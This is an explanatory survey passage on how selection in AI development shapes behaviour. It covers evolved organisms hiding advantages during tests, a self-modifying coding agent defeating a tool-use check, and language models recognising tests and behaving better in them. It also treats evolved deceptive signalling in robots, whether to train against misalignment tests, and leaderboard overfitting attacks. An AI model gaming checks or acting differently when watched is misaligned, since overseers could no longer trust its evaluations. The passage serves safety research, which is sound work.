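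An invented example shows why this can succeed. Suppose that an ordinary organism leaves two copies per round and one that performs the task leaves three. A mutant that performs the task half the time leaves 2.5 on average, so after ten rounds of unrestricted growth its lineage is 9.3 times as large as an ordinary one. Half of such mutants fail the test, but the average across all of them is still 4.7 times as large. The mutant faces the test once, while its advantage compounds every round. (Later mutations would bring further tests.)

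Ofria succeeded when he tracked replication rates along each lineage in the main environment, instead of relying on a separate test, and removed any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could then no longer keep an advantage by hiding it during testing.

Avida organisms are programs, not neural networks, and they went through many rounds of mutation and testing. The case shows that selection alone can make programs behave differently inside and outside a test. It also shows that realistic inputs may not prevent this if a candidate can vary its behaviour at random and needs to pass only once.

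### Evolutionary search with language models

Language models can now write the variations that an evolutionary search selects from. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that uses a language model to repeatedly modify its own code, while the model's weights stay fixed. The system tests each new version on programming problems, stores working versions in an archive, and picks from the archive which versions to modify next. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of one set of problems, compared with 20% for the original.

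The developers also tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent achieved a perfect score by defeating the check instead of solving the problem. The runner-up scored 1.67 out of 2 without doing so, so a developer who kept only the top scorer would have chosen the wrong agent. Such exploits were more common when the agents could see the checking code. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, the exploit was easy to find because the system recorded every change.

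This exploit came from a change written by a language model, not from random noise, and the model could read both the instructions and the agent's code. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model had a tendency to cheat or made a change that happened to defeat the check. Selection by score would have favoured the change in either case.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared how well evolutionary search and reinforcement learning found loopholes in 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations, removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 had the same loopholes but were set in fictional worlds. A language model wrote plans for scoring highly under the rules, and a second model simulated the results. The first model was not instructed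 to look for loopholes.

Reinforcement learning updated the first model's weights. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, left them unchanged and used a language model to combine and rewrite texts from a population. Liu and colleagues also tested independent sampling, which took all its plans from the original model in a single round. Every method could try the same number of plans. The table gives the average share of known loopholes that each method found.

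| Method | Historical rules (%) | Planted loopholes (%) | Fictional worlds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning was ahead on the historical rules, about level with evolutionary search on the planted loopholes, and behind on the fictional worlds. Evolutionary search beat independent sampling only on the planted loopholes, so repeated selection added little elsewhere. However, a model later trained by reinforcement learning on only the historical rules beat the reinforcement learning results in the last two columns by more than 15 points. That figure is for the model's best checkpoint, so it may partly reflect the winner's curse.

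A language model labelled whether each plan matched a known loophole, and its labels agreed with human labels in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The simulated institutions are much simpler than real ones. The study also selected among texts, so it provides little evidence about which traits would spread if developers selected among networks.

### Does selection explain evaluation awareness?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites early signs in Anthropic's models. Claude 3 Opus spontaneously remarked on being tested during an information-retrieval task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often identify the purpose of alignment tests. Fortune (2025) reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed this awareness in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially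 when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but said its tests needed to be more realistic.

This awareness can affect behaviour. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic and two outside evaluators found that Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave better when it recognised a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, one of those evaluators, described more direct evidence in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks from another transcript. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's similar finding that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of testing sometimes made misaligned actions more likely.

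If models that recognise tests behave better in them, a developer who releases the model with the best safety score will tend to release a more aware one. The earlier formula for correlated traits gives an idea of the size. Suppose a developer chooses the best of eight candidates, awareness has a correlation of 0.3 with the safety score, and the candidates mention testing in 5% of transcripts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of eight has an expected score 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected rate of mentioning tests is higher by

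$$0.3 \times 1.42 \times 2 \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

These numbers are invented, and the effect would be larger if the candidates varied more or if each winner became the starting point for the next round. But a single choice among a few similar models can't easily explain large increases. Hobbhahn reports awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. The second model came from OpenAI, so the two models' training differed in more than one way.

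Part of the ability probably comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied two open models at successive stages of training. They used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test questions from ordinary conversations. The probe worked to some extent on the base models, which had only been pretrained. It worked better after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and later training made little difference. But test questions differ from ordinary conversations in style, so the probe may have partly detected exam-like writing.

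Heidari and colleagues also had a language model check the two models' answers for signs of awareness. The table gives the share of answers with at least a weak sign.

| Training stage | 7 billion weights (%) | 32 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| After training for reasoning | 3.2 | 6.1 |

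Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The increase after supervised fine-tuning is still notable because both models were further trained versions of the same base models, so selection between rival networks is not needed to explain it.

Reinforcement learning is another likely cause, since a model may earn more reward if it works out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that reasoning about tests or graders increased between early and late reinforcement learning checkpoints in the family of OpenAI's o3 model. Those models still rarely recognised a test of their preferences and then chose against the grader. But reinforcement learning doesn't always increase awareness of tests. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a model prepared for the experiments showed awareness in its written reasoning in 0–1% of episodes, both before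 reinforcement learning and at later checkpoints. The rate was 6–23% for the base model and a control.

The cause of evaluation awareness may also differ between models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn attributes the experimental model's awareness mainly to reinforcement learning for capabilities, and Sonnet 4.5's mostly to alignment fine-tuning, though he was not certain about Sonnet. General capability probably contributes too. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to detect tests increased with model size, following a power law.

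These explanations are compatible. Pretraining can teach a model what tests look like, greater capability can make it better at recognising them, and later training can make it more likely to use or mention that knowledge. Selection among finished models could add to all of these effects, but the studies of training stages and model sizes did not compare released models with the candidates their developers rejected. The evidence that selection contributes is therefore indirect, and is mainly the finding that a model's awareness of being tested can improve its behaviour on the test.

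Selecting against test awareness is also difficult, because developers can most easily observe what a model writes. Heidari and colleagues found almost no correlation across prompts between the probe's internal signal and visible signs of awareness. If the two are also uncorrelated across candidate models, rejecting models that mention tests would mostly favour models that recognise tests without mentioning them.

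## Selection among models that compete or cooperate

In the methods described so far, a network's score has mostly depended on the network and the test. When networks play against each other, it also depends on who else is in the population. Biologists call this frequency dependence, because a trait's advantage changes with how common it is. The population may then have no best member, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. An earlier example produced such a cycle from noisy scores, but cycles also occur in games without luck.

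Suppose every network in a population always plays the same move in rock-paper-scissors. At the start, 60% play rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. A win earns 2 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the current shares of the three moves, their average scores are

$$f_{\text{rock}} = r + 2s, \qquad f_{\text{paper}} = p + 2r, \qquad f_{\text{scissors}} = s + 2p$$

Roulette selection multiplies each share by its score and divides by the population's mean score, which in this game is always 1.

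| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start (%) | 60.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Score in round 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Share after round 1 (%) | 60.0 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Score in round 2 | 0.84 | 1.48 | 0.68 |
| Share after round 2 (%) | 50.4 | 41.4 | 8.2 |

Rock does worse in the second round although the rock networks have not changed. Paper does better, scoring 1.48 points, because it meets many rock players. Against an equal mixture of the three moves, it would score 1.00, as would rock and scissors. By the fifth round, paper makes up three-quarters of the population and scissors has the highest score.

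The swings also grow. The three scores in any round add up to 3, and three positive numbers with that sum have a product of at most 1. Each round multiplies the product $rps$ by the product of the scores, so $rps$ shrinks unless all three scores are equal. In a finite population, one move eventually disappears. If scissors disappears first, paper takes over, even though a single scissors player would then beat everyone in the population. Stronger selection makes this happen sooner. Truncation to the top 20% would fill the population with paper in one round.

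A developer who watched only the average score would notice none of this, because that score stays at 1 throughout. The average win rate is also constant in any population that plays only against itself, so measuring progress requires opponents from outside the population or from its past.

### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used PBT to train agents to play Capture the Flag. Each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. The agents saw only the screen and their game points. They trained in teams of two, in five-minute games on randomly generated maps.

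Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing, because one result at the end of thousands of actions gave them too little guidance. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. If $\rho_t$ is the event at time $t$, $w$ the agent's table of rewards and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the two loops maximized

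$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathrm{P}(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

Reinforcement learning trained each agent on its internal rewards, and PBT selected the rewards that led to more wins.

The population had 30 agents. The program periodically paired each agent with another and estimated how often a team of two copies of the first would beat a team of two copies of the second. It used a 70% threshold to decide whether the weaker agent should copy the stronger one's weights, rewards and hyperparameters. Most of the copied settings, including the rewards, then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The estimates came from Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which give each player a single number. Such ratings can't represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because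 the formula always predicts that the higher-rated player will win.

The agent that Jaderberg and colleagues analysed began training with a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. Defence of the home base became more common as the penalty grew. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.

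In a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The agents reacted faster and hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for the humans. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often. Agents trained against themselves with hand-tuned rewards never reached the level of strong human players.

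The researchers also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. After six hours on one fixed, complex map that the agents had not trained on, the testers could win consistently by mapping the agents' preferred routes and coordinating their own moves to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. Predictable routes probably did little harm to an agent playing against other members of the population, none of which could adapt to one opponent over hours on one map. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping such populations diverse as one of the method's limitations.

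### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind called it the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without game restrictions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues designed its training partly to avoid cycles, as they describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. An agent that trains only against its current self can get caught in such cycles, learning to beat its latest habits while forgetting how to beat older ones.

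One known remedy is fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against an equal mixture of all its past versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each move a third of the time. But many old versions are easy to beat, and the agent learns little from playing them. The league therefore chose opponents in proportion to how often they beat the agent. If three past players beat the agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, the agent played them in those proportions.

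The league contained 12 learning agents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, trained against past players from the whole league and against themselves.
- Three main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find weaknesses in them.
- Six league exploiters trained against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

All the agents started from a network that had learned to imitate human games. The developers periodically reset the exploiters to that network so they would look for new strategies. Exploiters could be specialists because their purpose was to improve the main agents. In a rock-paper-scissors league, an exploiter would learn scissors whenever the main agent played too much paper, so scissors could not stay rare for long.

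The agents trained for 44 days and added copies of themselves to the league, producing almost 900 players. This is selection only in a loose sense, because the league kept old players as opponents and the agents learned through gradient-based reinforcement learning. The results therefore show more about how opponents shape a model than about the effects of selecting survivors.

Vinyals and colleagues tested what the exploiters contributed in shorter runs on one map, with one race. The Elo ratings below measure the main agents' play against a separate set of test opponents. The last column measures how well a whole league resists exploitation (higher is better).

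| League | Elo rating | Resistance to exploitation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35 |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62 |

By the standard Elo formula, a 284-point lead corresponds to winning about 84% of games. Elo ratings can fail to reveal forgetting, however. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for self-play combined with past opponents, but its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the combined method.

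In anonymous online matches, AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the network that had only imitated humans ranked above 84%. The main agents probably became more robust during training, since the main exploiters became less successful against them and they did better against opponents kept out of the league. But Vinyals and colleagues note that the online matches don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is to someone who plays it repeatedly. In Capture the Flag, repeated play exposed the agents' weakness.

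### Individual and group selection

Some games reward cooperation, and selection can then favour opposite behaviour depending on who meets whom and whose score counts. Suppose each individual meets one partner. A helper pays a cost $c$ and gives its partner a benefit $b$, and a share $p$ of the population are helpers. Let $r$ be the relatedness of partners, meaning how much more likely they are than random pairs to share the trait. A helper's partner is also a helper with probability $r + (1-r)p$, while a non-helper's partner is a helper with probability $(1-r)p$. The difference is $r$, so a helper's expected score exceeds a non-helper's by

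$$rb - c$$

Individual selection favours helping only if the partner's gain, multiplied by the relatedness between helper and partner, exceeds the helper's loss. This condition is called Hamilton's rule, and the biologist William Hamilton published it in 1964. If a helper loses 1 point and its partner gains 3, a helper scores 1 point less than a non-helper among unrelated partners and 2 points more among identical ones. Helpers and non-helpers score the same at a relatedness of one third.

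Group selection compares whole groups by their total or average score. Each helper raises its group's total by $b - c$, so groups with more helpers win even if non-helpers score higher than helpers within each group.

### Which arrangements produced cooperation

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) compared these forms of selection in two five-player games. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so agents destroy their own supply if they pick as fast as they can. In both games, selfish behaviour benefits the agent at first but later harms everyone.

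The researchers trained 50 agents with PBT and drew five for each game. Some agents also had a reward network, a tiny neural network that used all five players' recent rewards to compute an amount to add to the agent's own reward. Reinforcement learning trained the agents within each game, while the outer loop evolved the weights of the reward networks.

The program matched agents either at random or assortatively, which meant that the most cooperative agents played with each other. For Cleanup, it ranked agents by how long they had spent cleaning in their last game. For Harvest, it counted agents as cooperative if they had earned less than the other players, although an agent could also earn less because it was incompetent.

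| Matching | Reward network | What the reward network's selection depended on | Total reward of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | Zero in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | – | The same as with random matching |
| Assortative | One per agent | The agent's own score | High in both |
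| Random | Shared by all five players | The group's total score | High in both |

Assortative matching alone did not help, probably because reinforcement learning kept training each agent to maximize its own apple count. Cooperation required both cooperative partners and rewards that the outer loop could change.

In the last arrangement, the program still selected the agents' other weights by individual score, and group selection acted only on the reward networks. All five players used the same reward network, which gave them a relatedness of 1 for that component, so a selfish network could not profit from generous ones in the same group. This arrangement did about as well as a reward that researchers had designed by hand in earlier work, and it didn't require anyone to identify the cooperative agents.

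The evolved rewards differed between games. In Cleanup, it was enough to reward agents when other agents were rewarded. The rule that evolved in Harvest was more complicated, and Wang and colleagues think this may have been needed to stop agents from overharvesting. A version of the reward network that used agents' expected future rewards instead of their recent ones was less stable and generally did worse. All versions assumed that agents could observe each other's rewards perfectly, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise or deception in later experiments.

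Random matching doesn't always prevent cooperation, though. In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) studied 50 agents that each followed the gradient of their own reward, with no copying or selection. Pairs of agents played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent chose its next move based on both players' last moves. Some agents kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new random partner after each round of learning.

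With fixed partners, agents in the prisoner's dilemma soon learned to defect and kept defecting. With random partners, they first moved towards defection, but the population ended up mostly cooperating. Random partners also produced higher average rewards in the three other games. In one of these, mutual defection damages a shared environment and leaves each player with −5 points. Agents with fixed partners learned to cooperate about two-thirds of the time in that game, while those with random partners learned to cooperate fully.

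Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to forgiving strategies, which continue to cooperate after a defection and so give selfish learners a way back to mutual benefit. The population has to include such strategies for others to learn from. Populations of about ten were large enough for cooperation to appear consistently. When small neural networks replaced tables of probabilities, populations of 50 cooperated reliably if their initial strategies were extreme and varied, but often failed to cooperate if those strategies were more uniform.

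Merrill and McAvoy's agents could respond directly to a partner's last move in a simple two-player game, while Wang and colleagues' agents had to learn from images in groups of five. This may explain the different results under random matching. The newer study also shows that a change in a population's cooperation isn't necessarily due to selection, since changing partners had a large effect on learning alone.

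### Misleading signals in evolved robots

The same conditions can determine whether signals are honest. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved robots that searched an arena for food. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for the same time at the poison. Robots could also emit blue light, which others could see from a distance. Emitting light did not directly affect a robot's score, but attracting others could lower it, because only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once.

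Each experiment ran for 500 generations with 100 simulated colonies. The researchers made colonies of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones. As parents, they selected either the best 20% of all robots (individual selection) or every robot in the best 20% of colonies (colony selection). They repeated each of the four combinations of relatedness and selection method 20 times and compared the results with those from colonies whose blue lights were disabled.

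| Colony | Individual selection | Colony selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical robots | Useful signals, more food points | Useful signals, more food points |
| Ten unrelated robots | Misleading signals, fewer food points | Useful signals, more food points |

Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs robots were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved first. Early robots emitted light at random, so the food became the brightest place once robots gathered there, and selection favoured robots that approached blue light. After that, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food. If designers want well-fed colonies, lighting up away from the food is a deceptive trait in the sense used earlier, because it raises a robot's own score and lowers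 the colony's.

Colony selection prevented this, but among robots that could not emit light, unrelated robots under colony selection performed worst of all. A colony's mean score averages out most of the differences between its members. If ten unrelated robots have independent scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$. Choosing the top 20% of colonies then raises the mean score by only $0.44\sigma$, compared with $1.40\sigma$ for choosing the top 20% of robots, because poor foragers in good colonies still become parents. With identical robots, a colony's average reflects a single controller, so selection isn't weakened in this way.

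Populations could also settle on a useful but less effective signal. Under colony selection, identical robots evolved to signal near food in 12 runs and near poison in eight. Signalling near food earned about 260 points and signalling near poison earned 197, but no population switched in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would have misled its colony unless the others also changed their response.

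Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined unrelated robots under individual selection in more detail. They measured how well blue light indicated the direction of the food. Each robot's view had four quarters, which they ranked by brightness. If $p_q$ is how often the food lay in the quarter with rank $q$, the information in the light is

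$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q$$

This measure is 0 if brightness is unrelated to the food's direction and 1 if brightness predicts the direction perfectly. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. If the food were equally likely to be in any of the other three quarters, that peak would mean it lay in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

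The information then fell sharply as robots evolved to emit less light near the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there, but 11.2% still did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by revealing the food, and selection against doing so weakened. Even at the end, the light pointed weakly towards the food because so many robots gathered there. These robots therefore mostly withheld information. The 2007 experiment, in which colonies did worse with lights than without them, is stronger evidence that signalling did harm.

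The controllers in these experiments had 30 or 33 weights. In the 2007 version, each output depended on a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, and the only memory was a trace of having touched food or poison, which halved about every 0.7 seconds. Such a network can't represent what another robot believes or plan to mislead it. The experiments show that selection can produce misleading signals in networks that can do neither, if individuals compete for something scarce and their signals affect each other's scores.

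The robot experiments provide little evidence about how often deception would emerge in larger networks. Each run started from random weights and tested 500,000 controllers, far more than a developer compares when choosing a language model. But a language model has already learned from human text how people mislead each other, so it might need much less selection. Models tested separately cannot gain by misleading one another. The closest parallel to the competing robots would be agents from rival developers that share a marketplace, where each developer keeps whichever version earns most. A team of copies of one model, scored on its joint result, is more like a colony of identical robots, in which useful signals evolved.

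## Choosing among finished models with tests, leaderboards and user trials

Each time developers of large language models choose a checkpoint or a release, they carry out one round of selection on a small population, though they rarely breed models over hundreds of rounds. How well this selection filters out misaligned models depends on the quality of the test and on whether the developers have already trained the candidates to pass it.

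### Discarding models that fail

In 2025 alignment researchers debated whether developers should train against a misalignment test or keep it for use after training. The case for keeping it starts with a hypothetical developer who has a long list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer trains a model with a randomly chosen method and, if it fails the test, discards it and tries other methods until a model passes.

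Of every 100 models trained this way, ten are aligned, and nine of those pass. Ninety are misaligned, and nine of those pass too. A model that passes is therefore aligned with a probability of 50%. If $A$ means that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes, Bayes' rule gives the general result:

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

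This test multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. A second, independent test of the same quality raises them to 9:1, a probability of 90%. With one test, 18 models in 100 pass. The expected number of training runs is one divided by the pass rate, so the developer needs 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

| Candidates that are aligned (%) | Test | Passing models that are aligned (%) | Expected runs |
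|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One test, 90% accurate | 50 | 5.6 |
| 10 | Two independent tests, 90% accurate | 90 | 11.1 |
| 1 | One test, 90% accurate | 8 | 9.3 |
| 1 | Two independent tests, 90% accurate | 45 | 55.6 |
| 1 | One weak test that 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models pass | 2 | 2.2 |

With the weak test, the developer soon finds a model that passes, but it is almost certainly misaligned. So this approach needs a reasonable share of aligned candidates, good tests, or enough money to discard many models.

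It also needs tests that make different mistakes. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, a model that passes both has a 64% probability of being aligned, instead of 90%. This could happen if some models recognise both as tests.

The candidates must also differ. Suppose the developer has only one method, with a 10% chance that it always produces aligned models and a 90% chance that it never does. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability is 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. A developer who keeps going will eventually get a pass whether or not the method works, so across all such projects the chosen model is aligned only 10% of the time on average. Real candidates fall between this case and full independence, since the same team often trains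 them on much the same data. Each failure should therefore make the developer more doubtful about the next model that passes.

### Training against the same test

The developer could instead add a penalty to the training objective for failing the test. Gradient descent then changes the weights in whatever way most easily raises the chance of passing. If a small change would make a misaligned model pass, and a much larger one would be needed to make it aligned, training will probably make the small change. Nearly every model then passes, so passing no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones. The odds that a passing model is aligned stay near 1:9, or about a 10% chance.

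Discarding models that fail a test does not push them towards passing it, so the misaligned models that get through are those the test would have missed anyway.

Other researchers replied that this comparison ignores how training against a test can change the share of models that are aligned, as well as making the test less informative. Suppose training raises the aligned share from 10% to 60% and every model then passes. The test no longer helps to identify aligned models, but a single run produces one 60% of the time. A developer who instead discards models that fail needs an average of 5.6 runs to get one that passes, and that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training raises the share only to 30%, discarding is more likely to yield an aligned model.

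The number of runs a developer can afford also matters. Suppose a developer has two independent tests and money for three runs. If the developer keeps both tests for the end, there is a 25% chance that at least one of the three models passes both. If the developer instead trains against one test, and this raises the share of aligned models to 30% without making the other test less accurate, there is a 71% chance that at least one model passes the second test, and a model that passes has a 79% chance of being aligned. Keeping both tests for the end gives more confidence in a model that passes, but usually none will.

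Similarity between the weights of passing and failing models doesn't show what training will do. The rest of the training objective might already favour failing the test so strongly that a small penalty for failing changes little. An aligned model's weights might also be just as close.

The same reply suggests that the effect of rewarding good behaviour depends on when in training it happens. Early on, a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour, so the reward could shape habits that last. Later, the same reward might only teach a capable model to hide its faults. Some tests could do harm at any stage. If a test penalises models for admitting mistakes, a mostly aligned model with a few faults may fail while one that conceals its faults passes. Training against such a test could lower the share of models that are aligned.

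A developer can also use the test to compare training methods instead of individual models. Testing a few inexpensive models from each method shows which methods usually produce models that fail, and the developer can drop those methods before the main run. All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows what share of real candidates is aligned or how often a misaligned one would pass.

### Between discarding and training

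Development usually falls between these two cases. Developers often want the highest score rather than just a passing one, and this can change the result even if they don't train against the test.

Suppose aligned models average 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 5, while misaligned models average 61 with a standard deviation of 10. A pass mark of about 74 gives the same 90% accuracy as before. If 10% of candidates are aligned, a model that scores 85 has about a 71% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 44% at 95 points and 13% at 100, because misaligned models' scores vary more and they earn most of the very high ones. With 20 candidates, the top aligned model scores about 4 points higher on average than the top misaligned one. With 1,000 candidates, the two are about level. If the developer instead accepts any model that passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%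 however many candidates the developer tries.

Developers also repair models that fail. Of 100 projects that each train one model and fine-tune it until it passes, ten start with an aligned model and, if the repairs do no damage, end with one. Nine start with a misaligned model that passes at once. The other 81 start with a misaligned model that fails. If $g$ is the share of those 81 that the repairs make truly aligned, the final percentage of aligned models is

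$$10 + 81g$$

If one repaired model in six is truly aligned, the result is 23.5%, which is better than no testing but much worse than discarding. Repair matches the 50% from discarding only if about half of the repaired models are truly aligned. Repair needs one full training run instead of 5.6, so developers will often be tempted to use it even when it gives a worse model.

Automated search can make the same compromise much faster. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes searches that use a benchmark to select among programs written by a language model, so the fitting to the benchmark is visible in the programs' code.

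### How reuse wears out a test

A test that developers use many times can become less reliable even if they never train on its questions, because they learn something about those particular questions from each score. This problem is different from a test measuring the wrong thing.

The number of models alone does little harm. If developers fix $k$ models in advance and test them on $n$ random items, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

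$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, the chance that any score is off by more than 2.5 percentage points is less than 1%. With a million models, the chance that any score is off by more than 3 points is at most 3%.

This guarantee no longer applies if developers use earlier scores to design later models. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrated this with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The kept submissions are, on average, slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's questions, and the vote adds up their small advantages. With the 4,000 questions that Blum and Hardt used, 1,000 random submissions would produce a final entry that appears about 61% accurate. On new questions, it would be right half the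 time.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reveals less. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is one percentage point, it can announce only about 100 improvements however many submissions it receives. When a leaderboard announces every score precisely, its error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than about

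$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, which kept the bias small under the attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, its rankings were very close to the official ones. Reusing a test often does little harm, and Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because people who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

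The Ladder's protection weakens when someone has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

Evidence from real competitions suggests that reusing test data usually inflates scores only slightly. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants could see their scores on one part of the test data throughout, but on the other part only at the end. Scores on the two parts agreed closely, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Among the top entries, the effect of reuse was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were competitions that had very small test sets, one with only 90 items in the visible part, or that had not divided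 the data at random. For competitions scored by accuracy, the results suggested that a reasonable minimum is 10,000 test items.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) broke the usual rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models and compared two ways of choosing the best of 30: by test score, and by score on a separate validation set. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, both methods led to the same model in nearly half of the runs. Using the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and it barely changed the ranking of different types of model.

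Fregonara and colleagues cite one explanation, which is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand of them have far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites another, that reusing a benchmark can do less harm when each question has many possible answers.

Modern language models are harder to compare because developers care about many qualities at once. With one overall score, the Ladder reveals something only when a model sets a new record. With ten separate scores, many more models can be the best under some weighting of the scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied how many test items are needed to track the best of $k$ models under every possible weighting. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of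 items needed grows with $\log k$. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to $\log k$, the number of items needed can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 1,000 models to a million doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by about 32.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a random rule for sending every question to one of two models, and the attacker combined the promising rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed separate task scores for submissions that no earlier one dominated, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. When it showed only new records in the overall score, this happened about half as often. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, and it is unclear how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

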